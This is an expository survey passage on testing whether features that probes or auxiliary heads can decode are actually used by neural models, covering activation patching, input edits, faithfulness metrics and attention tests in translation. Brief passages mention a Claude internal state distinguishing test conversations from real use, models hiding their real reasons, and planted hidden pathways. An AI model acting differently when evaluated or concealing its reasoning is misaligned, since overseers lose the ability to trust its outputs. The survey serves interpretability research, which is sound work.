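*Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation* (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studied translation from French into English and found gender information in the vectors of every token in both the encoder and the decoder. It concluded that gender reaches the output by several pathways. A head trained to predict gender could therefore succeed at any of these positions, and its success wouldn't show which ones mattered. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the difference between available and used information as well established.

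### Counting objects in images

Later experiments have measured both readability and effect on the output at the same places in a network. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) did this with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch at every layer. It produces its answer from a separate summary vector called the CLS token. They trained the network to count black squares and rectangles in simple images of 1 to 10 objects until it made no errors on training or test images.

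To measure readability, they fitted linear probes that predict the total count from a single vector. To measure effect, they ran the network on two images with different counts, copied a vector from one run into the same layer and position in the other, and checked whether the answer changed.

In the last layers, probes could read the count from an object's vector with over 90% accuracy, but copying that vector had no effect on the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token also passed 90% in the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the last few layers.

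The reverse also happened in the middle layers. Probes recovered the count poorly from object vectors there, but when Huang and Chang replaced a square's vector in a one-object image with the same square's vector from a two-object image, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. The square was identical in both images, so the vector must have carried something about the rest of the scene.

They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, though the copied vectors did not carry an exact count. When they copied the rectangle's vector from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 and never reached 3. They suggest that attention is still moving information from the objects to the CLS token in the middle layers and has finished by the last layers, so the count that can be read from the final object vectors would no longer be used.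 The experiments cover one small network and one artificial task, but they show that a head placed where the count is easiest to read could be reading a copy that no longer affects the answer.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a visible symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer must track a belief, the probability of each unseen state given the symbols so far. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave language models long sequences of such symbols and looked for the belief in the models' hidden states.

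They also tested whether the belief affected predictions. They took 1,024 pairs of sequences in which the two sequences had different most likely states. For each pair, they ran the model on one sequence and replaced its hidden state at one layer and position with the hidden state from the other. If the model used the belief there, its prediction should shift to the one implied by the other sequence's belief. They tried replacing the whole hidden state, and also ran narrower versions that replaced only the part the probe relied on.

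In Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, the replacements generally redirected the prediction. They failed in the first three layers on sequences with noisy symbols and a slowly changing unseen state. Probes could already read the belief well there, but even replacing the whole hidden state did not redirect the prediction.

In OLMo-2-1B, probes read the belief well, but the interventions failed entirely. This model also predicted the sequences less well than it could have. A full replacement close to the output should make a model predict roughly what it would have predicted for the other sequence. The failure of this replacement in OLMo suggests that the model's ordinary predictions don't follow the belief either.

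Dai and colleagues also tested a simpler quantity, the prediction from the last symbol alone. Probes could easily read it from Qwen's states on both kinds of sequence they compared. When the last symbol almost revealed the unseen state, changing this quantity redirected the output nearly as well as changing the true belief. When prediction required a longer memory, changing it had essentially no effect. So the same model can store the same feature in both situations but use it in only one. A formality tag could likewise affect the output for "Are you kidding?" but not for a sentence that contains "Sir".

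### Features that matter somewhere else

A model may use a feature even when intervening on that feature has only a small effect. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer Transformers to close nested brackets, as in "([{}])". To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

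Probes could read the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets from the hidden states. Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opener, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link.

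The networks probably used depth and distance on the way to the answer and could do without them at the point where the researchers removed them, which would explain why both look unused here. In a further experiment, interventions on the vectors that determine where attention goes suggested that depth and distance help to find the matching bracket.

Larger studies also find a mixture of used and unused features. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles by repeatedly updating their hidden states. Linear probes could read many properties of the tasks, but removing the directions the probes relied on had little effect, or about as much as removing random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split hidden states into many separate features. When both the probe and the model's output were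 sensitive to a set of features, removing them changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. A successful probe may therefore combine features the model uses with others it doesn't.

### When the model is wrong and the probe is right

Information seems most clearly unused when a readout is correct but the model's output is wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied such cases in Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved at many points during training. Each prompt contained six names with a task for each, distracting text, and a request for one person's task. Guessing among the six tasks would be right 16.7% of the time.

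During training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of a probe for the correct task rose from 26.1% to 97.2%, while the model's accuracy reached only 61.0%. At the end of training, the probe identified the correct task on 95.3% of the prompts the model got wrong.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap and took it as evidence that the answer was present but not used. In one test, a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance.

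Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample to this reading. Suppose the correct answer Z is either 0 or 1, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The score for answer 1 is then −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The model picks answer 0 both times, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1, even though a probe on its hidden state can be right every time. But Z can also be recovered exactly from the scores, so the information did affect the output layer, though not enough to change the model's answer.

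A claim that a model uses a feature therefore has to specify which output the feature affects. With these scores, the probability of answer 1 rises from 12% to 27% when Z changes from 0 to 1. If the two answers were "du" and "Sie", the correct tag would more than double the probability of "Sie", but a model that always picks the more probable answer would still produce "du".

Ravulapalli and Chadha then compared a classifier fitted to Pythia's last hidden state with one fitted to its scores for the possible answers. Late in training, on prompts the model got wrong, they detected no advantage for the hidden state. The test was small, with 193 such prompts and only 20 training examples for each answer, so it doesn't rule out a loss of information.

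They also tried to repair the errors by pushing the hidden state towards the probe's answer. At the end of training, this fixed 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a push of equal size in a random direction. This shows that the probe's answer can be used to steer the model but, as they acknowledge, not that the model uses the same direction without the push.

### What a failed readout can rule out

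The best argument for testing whether a feature can be recovered is that readability is necessary for use, even if it isn't sufficient. If a decoder state holds no information about the tag, nothing computed from that state alone can depend on the tag, so a failed readout could rule out an explanation. Ravichander and colleagues say that a negative probe result can mean more than a positive one. Elazar and colleagues go further, treating a property as unusable if a probe does no better than chance.

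Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) point out in *CausalGym* that, in a Transformer, information from the input must be present at some position in every layer to reach the output. They also found that readable directions are good places to intervene. In 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, they changed hidden states along the single direction that a probe had learned. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this shifted the odds between the two answers about thirtyfold on average, while random directions had almost no effect. However, the feature determines the correct answer in these tasks, and the model was right 89% of the time, so the results don't show how often a readable feature goes unused.

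The elimination argument depends on how good the probe is. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that a representation can affect behaviour even if the probes that someone tried cannot decode it. The middle-layer object vectors in the counting experiment are close to such a case. In the hidden Markov experiments, a probe restricted to the 9 main directions of variation read the belief well only in Qwen's early and late layers, which would have wrongly suggested that the middle layers had little of it. A probe using 243 directions read the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

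Whether a probe finds a feature also depends on how the feature is labelled. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Probes can recover the board, and changing the recovered board changes which moves the network predicts, so this information is both readable and used. But the network represents a piece more naturally as "mine" or "theirs" than as black or white. If m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and t is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the piece's colour is the product mt, with 1 for black and −1 for white. If all four combinations of m and t are equally common, no weighted sum of m and t correlates with that product. A linear probe for colour would then fail on a state that contained only m and t, even though they determine the colour exactly.

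A stronger probe avoids such misses, but given the uniqueness result of Nikolaou and colleagues, a sufficiently powerful one would rule out almost nothing. The argument is also limited by position, because a later layer can still retrieve the tag from the encoder through attention even if it is missing from one decoder state.

Training with an auxiliary head can reshape the model's internal state to suit the head, so the head is less likely than a probe to miss a feature because it is awkwardly encoded. But this also means the head will seldom fail to predict a feature it was trained on, so it will seldom give grounds to rule out that the model uses that feature.

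## How to test whether a recovered feature was used

An accurate head changes its answer whenever the feature it predicts changes in the input. In the invented translator that stores the formality tag but chooses its pronoun based on the word "Sir", swapping the tag flipped the head's answer in all 1,000 sentences and never changed the pronoun. A change in the head's answer therefore isn't evidence that the model used the feature, and a test of use has to check a claim that goes beyond the head's accuracy.

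A suitable claim to test is that the features the head can recover when the model chooses a word are the ones that word depends on. If so, changing a feature that the head recovers at that point should usually change the word, and changing one it fails to recover usually shouldn't. For example, when a system that summarizes basketball games from a table writes "50" for Russell Westbrook's points, the head should be able to recover that record from the decoder state, but probably not a bench player's rebounds.

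The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as recovered, such as the head giving the true value a probability of at least 0.9. If the head recovers every record at every word, the claim is almost certainly false, since no word depends on the whole table. If the head predicts a single feature and always recovers it, as with the formality tag, there is nothing to compare it with, and a test can only show in which sentences the tag matters.

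Researchers have judged explanations by asking whether people agree with them, by measuring whether they help with a task, by editing the input, and by editing the hidden state.

### Agreement and usefulness

To test for human agreement, researchers compare an explanation with the features that people mark as important. Lyu and colleagues argue that this measures only plausibility, unless models happen to reason as people do. Low agreement is also hard to interpret. If the explanation for a film review's positive rating lists "the" and "a" instead of "great", the explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may rely on those words.

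Usefulness tests measure whether an explanation helps a person or another model do a task. Schneider and Vlachos (2020) ran such a test on recovered inputs in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*. They froze a network that classifies pictures of clothing and trained a decoder to redraw each picture from the activations of one layer. Because the decoder itself can blur a picture, they also built a reference network with the same architecture and trained it only to reproduce pictures. They attributed a distortion to the classifier only if the reference network did not share it.

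The next test was to train new classifiers on the redrawn pictures. Pictures redrawn from the clothing classifier's last layer resembled the originals much less than the reference pictures did, with an error of 28.6 compared with 8.5. Yet a new classifier reached 89% accuracy on them and only 83% on the reference pictures. The advantage was smaller for two earlier layers, at 1.4 and 0.3 percentage points.

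This is good evidence that the last layer keeps what distinguishes a bag from a shirt and drops much of the rest. It is weaker evidence about what the classifier relied on. The last layer has ten numbers, one for each type of clothing, so a picture drawn from them can reveal the classifier's answer. Lyu and colleagues call this problem label leakage. Another of Schneider and Vlachos's results illustrates it. When they trained the decoder only to make the original classifier give the right answer, people could no longer recognise the pictures, but a new classifier reached 90.3% accuracy on them, compared with 88.2% when the decoder was trained only to redraw the originals.

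A stricter test of usefulness is whether the explanation helps predict the model's own outputs, including its mistakes. An explanation can pass this test too just by correlating with those outputs. In the "Sir" translator, anyone who guessed the pronoun from the head's answer would be right in 950 of 1,000 sentences.

### Editing the input

Editing the input is a direct way to test whether a model's answer depends on a feature. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, using versions of T5-base, an encoder-decoder model, that they had trained to answer questions and explain the answers. They inserted words into the input until the answer changed, and counted the new explanation as unfaithful if it mentioned none of the inserted words.

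In one example, the model had to judge whether "A tall person in a suit" followed from a description of a musician in a black suit. It answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. After the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", it answered "contradiction". Its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention blue.

Two methods were used to find insertions. One added random adjectives and adverbs, and the other used a second model trained to propose words likely to change the answer. Each method tried four candidates at each of four positions. Together, they exposed unfaithful explanations for 31% to 37% of the test examples in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 49% to 59% for commonsense questions, and 43% to 52% for a task of spotting the sentence that defies common sense.

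A longer search would probably find more failures, and the test covers only explanations given after an edit, so these percentages don't estimate how often the explanations are unfaithful overall. Atanasova and colleagues also acknowledge that an inserted word might redirect the model to another part of the input, which then determines the answer. They assume that such cases are rare and that an explanation should mention the inserted word anyway.

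A tester who changes a player's points from 23 to 32 in a basketball table should keep the target prefix the same and the table realistic. If the team's total stays the same, the table contradicts itself, and the system might react to the contradiction. Correcting the total avoids that problem but changes a second feature. The tester can separate the effects of the two changes by changing the points alone, the total alone, and then both.

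Changing both also helps detect cases where either one is enough to produce the output. Suppose a translator writes "Sie" if the input has either the polite tag or the word "Sir". When a sentence has both, removing only one doesn't change the pronoun, so testing them separately would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

Unnatural edits are common. In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel, Heess and colleagues had a language model judge which randomly inserted words made sense, and kept the best 20%. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), they reported that many insertions in the best 20% were still highly unnatural, and kept only the best 5%.

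Deleting parts of the input causes the same problem. Lyu and colleagues describe a remedy from image classification: delete the supposedly important features from the training data as well, then retrain the network. Some retrained networks remained fairly accurate without 90% of the input features, which suggests that earlier drops in accuracy came partly from how unusual the edited images were. But retraining produces a different network from the one that needed explaining.

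### Counting what the explanation leaves out

An explanation that repeats the whole input will always mention the inserted word, so it will always pass the test of Atanasova and colleagues. Siegel and colleagues made this objection in 2024. It applies fully to an auxiliary head, because training rewards the head for recovering as much of the input as possible.

One real case involves Llama 2, a family of language models. By the original test, the largest model's explanations looked most faithful on a set of commonsense questions, where they failed to mention a decisive word only 24% of the time. But they were wordy and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned unimportant words almost as often as decisive ones, and the correlation between a word's effect and its mention was only 0.08. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the explanations missed more decisive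 words, 29%, but the correlation was higher, at 0.41.

Their 2024 test measures a word's effect by how far it shifts the model's probabilities. This takes account of a shift from 1% to 49%, which leaves the top answer unchanged, and gives little weight to one from 49% to 51%, which might reverse it. The 2025 paper introduced a simpler version, Phi-CCT, that records only whether the top answer changes. Every edit then falls into one of four groups. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, who use the measure as a basis for training, label these groups like the results of a medical test:

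- TP (true positive): the edit changes the answer and the explanation mentions it
- FP (false positive): the edit changes nothing but the explanation mentions it
- FN (false negative): the edit changes the answer but the explanation omits it
- TN (true negative): the edit changes nothing and the explanation omits it

Phi-CCT is the correlation between the two yes-or-no outcomes:

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(FN + TN)(TP + FN)(FP + TN)]

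The score is 1 if the explanation mentions exactly the edits that mattered, and about 0 if whether it mentions an edit is unrelated to whether that edit mattered. If an explanation mentions every edit or none, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which Cheah and colleagues count as zero.

Replacing "mentioned" with "recovered" turns this into a test of an auxiliary head. Suppose a tester examines 200 pairs, each consisting of one input feature and one output token. For each pair she notes whether the head recovers the feature from the state that produced the token. She then changes the feature in the input and notes whether the token changes. These are her invented results:

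| | Token changes | Token stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature recovered | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Feature not recovered | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Precision is the share of recovered features that mattered, here 60/120 or 0.50. If the system presents a recovered feature as a reason for its output, it will be wrong half the time. A feature picked at random would matter 35% of the time, so recovery does better than chance, but it is too unreliable for anyone who wants to know the reason for a particular decision.

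Recall is the share of the features that mattered which the head recovered, here 60/70 or 0.86. This is more encouraging for a developer looking for the cause of a mistake. She can start with the 120 recovered features and set the other 80 aside, although she will overlook 10 that mattered. In this example, a feature's absence from the list is more informative than its presence, because 70 of the 80 absent features did not matter, while only 60 of the 120 recovered features did.

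The phi correlation is

φ = (60 × 70 − 60 × 10) / √(120 × 80 × 70 × 130) ≈ 0.39

So recovery and dependence are only moderately related, and a phi of 0.39 doesn't mean that 39% of the explanations are faithful. Phi is useful mainly for comparing heads, because a head can't raise it by recovering every feature. If this head had recovered all 200 features, recall would have been 1 and precision 0.35, but phi would have counted as zero.

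Both precision and phi depend on how often the edits change the output. Suppose the tester increases the number of edits that have no effect from 130 to 1,300, and the head recovers the same share of those features. The two cells in the "stays the same" column become 600 and 700. Recall is still 0.86, but precision falls to 0.09 and phi to 0.17, although the head hasn't changed. Effective edits can be this rare in practice. On one dataset in the 2025 paper, only 1.4% of the edits changed the answer of Qwen 2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model.

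Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, F-AUROC, based on recall and on the share of unimportant features that the explanation mentions. They obtained several pairs of these values by asking models for shorter or longer explanations. With a head, a tester could vary the probability that counts as recovery. F-AUROC runs from 0.5 for an uninformative explanation to 1. In the example, the explanation mentions 60 of the 130 unimportant features (46%) both before and after the extra edits, and F-AUROC calculated from this single threshold would be 0.70 in both cases.

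This measure was calculated only for instruction-tuned models, which can follow requests about length. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. However, the tasks mostly required common sense, so a good model's real reasons were probably also the ones that sounded best. The results may not hold when a model relies on something it has an incentive to hide.

The number of pairs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because ten edits to one sentence are weaker evidence than one edit to each of ten sentences. Siegel and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole examples when they calculated their margins of error.

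### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other. A faithful model should be self-consistent, but a model could also be self-consistent if it produced its answer and its explanation by separate internal processes that happened to agree. They ran several such tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, and the tests often disagreed with each other.

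Siegel and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper that if an edit changes the output, the tester has learned that the model's output depends on the edited feature in that context. Looking inside the model can also mislead. They mention a method meant to detect, from a model's activations, when the model gave an answer it had represented as false. Later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features.

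For auxiliary heads, I think the disagreement is partly about which claim is under test.

Suppose a translation model stores two copies of the formality tag in its hidden state, and the head reads one while the output layer uses the other. Changing the tag in the input changes both the head's answer and the pronoun, so the head passes the input test. The explanation "because the tag was polite" is also true of how the output depends on the input. But if a fault garbles only the copy that the output layer uses, the model will write the informal "du" while the head still returns "polite". A developer who trusted the head would then look for the fault in the wrong place. Claims about the hidden state therefore have to be tested on the hidden state itself, because input edits can support only claims about how the output depends on the input.

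Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, partly tests whether a feature was used. It estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. It estimates a contribution by hiding random groups of tokens and measuring how the output probabilities change, so it also runs the model on incomplete inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank describe it as a measure of self-consistency.

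### Removing a feature or copying it from another input

A tester can edit the hidden state by removing a feature or by giving it the value it has for another input. If the head reads the feature along a direction w, both edits fit one formula:

h_new = h + [(v − w·h) / (w·w)] w

The edit changes the head's reading from w·h to v and leaves the part of h perpendicular to w unchanged. Setting v to 0 removes the feature along w. Setting v to w·h′, where h′ is the hidden state for another input, copies the feature's value from that input. Researchers call this kind of copying "activation patching", and they often patch a whole hidden state instead of one direction.

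The hidden state of the "Sir" translator has one component for the tag and another for "Sir". Neither edit to the tag component affects the pronoun, so both edits correctly show that the translator doesn't use the tag.

Patching the whole state would be misleading. If a tester copies the state from a random polite sentence into the run on a random informal one, the pronoun changes about 90% of the time, but the patch carries over the trace of "Sir" along with the tag. A tester can avoid this by using pairs of sentences that differ only in their tags.

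According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removal tests whether the model performs worse without the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the expected behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known example of patching, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This specific change would have been unlikely if the label "Texas" had been wrong.

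Most interventions test less specific predictions. Šekrst and Geld discuss experiments in which a state inside a Claude model tracked the difference between test conversations and real use. They point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would have responded to the same interventions, so the experiments don't establish that the state represents a belief about being tested. Researchers can distinguish the candidate features by testing cases where only one is present, such as real conversations that look artificial.

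### Damage to other information

Removing a feature can damage unrelated information. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by comparing their erasures with random ones. They also gave the model the erased property back as an explicit label and retrained its final layer. If performance recovers, the loss of that property can account for the original drop.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the study with more precise methods. Instead of removing one probe direction after another, as the original method does, mean projection takes the average hidden state for each class, such as nouns, subtracts the average for all other classes, and removes that one direction. BERT predicted 94.1% of the words correctly before any removal. Afterwards the figures were:

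| Property removed | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, the original method needed 779 and 765 projections, about as many as the 768 dimensions of BERT's hidden state. It destroyed almost everything, and random removal did even more harm. Mean projection needed only 41 and 45, and its random control did almost no harm. Elazar and colleagues had concluded that BERT uses grammatical relations at this point, although their random control did nearly as much damage as the erasure. The new results support that conclusion much more strongly, but they also suggest that the original method greatly exaggerated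 how much the properties mattered. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linearly readable information about a property, gave similar results.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the quality of such edits directly. An edit is complete if it fully changes the target feature, and selective if it leaves other features unchanged. They measured both properties with new probes, trained on separate data in which the two features they studied were unrelated. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either one is low.

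One experiment tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target feature was whether the subject is singular or plural, and the feature that should stay unchanged was the number of the nearby noun, "keys". In the last layer, the best method for switching singular to plural scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, or 0.83 overall. The original removal method used the same probes but scored 0.33 and 0.78, or 0.46 overall.

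Canby and colleagues suggest that removing a feature does badly because the result has no natural counterpart. "Boy" can become "boys", but English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural. Part of the low score may come from the measurement, since the checking probes were not trained on states with grammatical number removed. Either way, for a feature such as formality, it seems safer to switch "polite" to "informal" than to erase the tag.

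No method was reliable in every layer. The best methods in layers 1 to 9 made nonlinear changes to the state, while the best one in layers 10 to 12 made linear changes. A linear edit that has no effect in an early layer may therefore have failed to change the feature properly. The model may also have another copy of the feature at a different position, so a tester should try several layers and positions before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

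### Hidden states that no input would produce

Even a precise edit can create a combination of values that never occurs when the model runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this happens with many methods. It is often harmless, but an unusual state can also activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never reach. The output may then change as expected for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works.

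A simple check is to measure how far the edited state lies from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, does this with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the ordinary states and Σ describes how they vary. By default, the library flags states with a distance above 2 and treats them as a serious concern if the edit also has a sizeable effect on the output. The cut-off needs care because distances grow with the number of dimensions. In a bell-shaped distribution with 100 dimensions, a typical state has a distance of about 10. Comparing edited states with a separate set of ordinary states would be safer than using a fixed cut-off.

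*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Patching a state should restore the behaviour, removing it should destroy the behaviour, patching unrelated states should do neither, and the results should hold for new examples.

Researchers can also check a test on a model whose workings they already know. For example, Lyu and colleagues describe shuffling the correct answers in a dataset and then planting a new clue, such as always using "the" in examples with one answer and "a" in examples with the other. A model that does better than chance must be using the clue, so a good test should detect that use.

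Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, used the same idea to study misleading interventions, by planting hidden pathways inside pretrained language models. Liu could identify which successful interventions had worked through a planted pathway by testing for unusual activity later in the network. When the pathway produced unusual activity in individual units, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance.

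Liu then applied the test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such activity, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% did for one method on a subject-verb agreement task. That method searches for the directions whose replacement best produces the expected answer, and Liu found that this kind of search selects for hidden pathways. A tester with an auxiliary head can avoid the search because the head's direction w is fixed before the test begins.

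## Checks on systems that write one token at a time

A classifier that labels a film review gives one answer to explain, and a tester who edits the review only has to check whether the label changes. A translation of twenty tokens involves twenty choices, and each may depend on different parts of the source. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the language model GPT-2. To predict "constitutionality" in a news sentence, the model needed only the earlier words "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". It didn't need "on Tuesday", though it might have needed that phrase to predict another word in the sentence.

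The decoder also reads the target prefix, the output written so far, which sometimes determines the next token almost regardless of the source. If an edit to the source changes an early token, every later token has a different prefix. An edit may also change the output's wording without changing its meaning.

### Holding the prefix fixed or letting it vary

Take the translator with the formality tag, which turns "Are you kidding?" into "Machen Sie Witze?" when the tag is polite and "Machst du Witze?" when it is informal. Suppose these are the probabilities it gives "Sie" as the second word (the numbers are invented):

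| First word | Polite tag | Informal tag |
|---|---|---|
| "Machen" | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| "Machst" | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If a tester swaps the tag to informal but keeps "Machen", the probability of "Sie" falls by 0.02. If the translator starts over with the informal tag, it writes "Machst" and the probability of "Sie" falls by 0.98. So the tag has a direct effect of 0.02 on "Sie" and an effect of 0.96 through the verb.

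The test measures whether the tag affects the choice of a word given the words before it if the prefix is fixed, and whether the tag affects the finished sentence if the prefix is free. For example, "Because the tag was polite" is a good explanation of why the German is polite, but a poor explanation of why "Sie" came after "Machen".

A tester can also apply the fixed-prefix test to a whole output y by comparing its probability under the original source x and the edited source x′:

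log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′) = Σₜ [log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) − log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x′)]

Each term is the direct effect of the edit on one token. Suppose swapping the tag lowers the probability of "Machen" from 0.90 to 0.05, which gives a term of 2.89, while the term for "Sie" is 0.02. An auxiliary head that recovers "polite" at both steps would then be wrong about the pronoun, because the tag had almost no direct effect on it, though it would be right about the verb.

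A fixed prefix can force the model to continue a text it would never have written. If the model writes its own prefix after the edit, tokens are hard to match, because the fifth word of the new output may correspond to the seventh word of the old one, or to nothing. The model may also paraphrase, turning "accessible to everyone" into "available to all", and a word-by-word comparison then records a change although the meaning is the same. The tester can instead compare a property, such as the politeness of the pronoun or the points a basketball summary reports. Editing something irrelevant also helps, because it shows how often the wording changes anyway.

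### Regenerating the whole output

An early method let the prefix vary. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, generated about 100 variations of a source sentence with a separate neural network and had the translation system translate each one from scratch. For each token yⱼ of the original translation, they then fitted a logistic regression:

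p(yⱼ appears in the new translation) = σ(θ₁ⱼφ₁ + θ₂ⱼφ₂ + … + θₙⱼφₙ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if the variation still contains source token i and 0 otherwise, so θᵢⱼ estimates how strongly output token j depends on source token i. Finally, they divided the tokens into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. The explanation is a set of these groups, which works well for phrases that the system translates as a unit.

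They tested the method on a translator with a known fault. In about 6,000 English-French training pairs where the French used the informal "tu", they added "However" to the start of the English. They mixed these with a million pairs that didn't contain the word. The trained system translated "However, you might think this is good" with "Tu peux penser", and the method strongly linked "However" to both "tu" and "peux". When they removed "However", the translation switched to the formal register.

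This is good evidence that the method can find a real dependence, although it comes from a single planted fault illustrated with a few sentences. With a free prefix, "However" may have affected "peux" only by making the system write "Tu" first, because "peux" is the verb form that goes with "tu".

The variations can cause mistakes too. One variation of "Students said they looked forward to his class" was "Some students said they really went to his class", which changes several words at once. If two source words usually disappear together, the regression can't separate their effects. The regression also uses only whether a token appears somewhere in the new translation, so replacing the token with a synonym counts as a disappearance.

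### Changing the attention at one step

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether attention weights explain the word the decoder writes. At one step, they kept the prefix fixed, changed the weights so that they no longer pointed to the same source word, and checked whether the German-English translation model still chose the same English word. They restored the weights before the next step, so no change carried over to later words.

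While translating one sentence, the translation model put most of its attention on "verfügbar" when it wrote "accessible". It still wrote "accessible" when all attention was removed from "verfügbar" and "alle" ("all") was given the most.

They reported the results separately for function words, such as "the" and "is", and content words, which carry more of the meaning:

| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
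|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Set them all to zero | 9% | 0% |

Function words made up 68% of the output, so at least one of the three changes left about 53% of all tokens the same. Moradi and colleagues attribute the difference between function and content words to the prefix, which is often enough to predict a function word. The end-of-sentence marker stayed the same in 94% of cases, so attention weights are a poor guide to why a translation stopped too early.

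The prefix explains only part of this, however. With no attention, commas were the only function words that survived. Most function words therefore seem to depend on the source, but not on one particular word. The encoder's vectors also contain information about neighbouring words, so the decoder can get some of the same information from a different vector. Removing attention may exaggerate this dependence, because the translator was never trained without it.

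They argue that weights can't justify a choice if contradictory weights lead to the same choice. This standard is strict because either of two parts of a source can be enough to produce a word, as in the earlier example of a sentence with both the polite tag and "Sir".

### Training attention to pass the test

The same team then turned the test into a score and trained models to do better on it. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, defined faithfulness as the share of output tokens that change under all three alterations. To raise it, they added a second term to the training loss:

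total loss = output loss + λ × log p(original word | altered attention)

The second term is lower when the original word becomes less probable under altered attention. Training had to start from a translator that already worked, because using both terms from the beginning went badly. The second term was also limited, because it could otherwise have grown large enough to disrupt training.

| | Content words that change | Function words that change | BLEU |
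|---|---|---|---|
| Czech-English, before | 78% | 33% | 19.68 |
| Czech-English, after | 89% | 82% | 20.40 |
| German-English, before | 76% | 32% | 24.85 |
| German-English, after | 89% | 86% | 25.21 |

The BLEU scores come from a separate comparison, which averaged three models of each kind and in which the ordinary models also had extra training. In one example, the ordinary model translated a German sentence meaning "it's all here, it's all online" as "it's all right it's all online", while the new model wrote "here". Moradi and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model relied too much on common English phrases and that the second term made the decoder rely more on the source.

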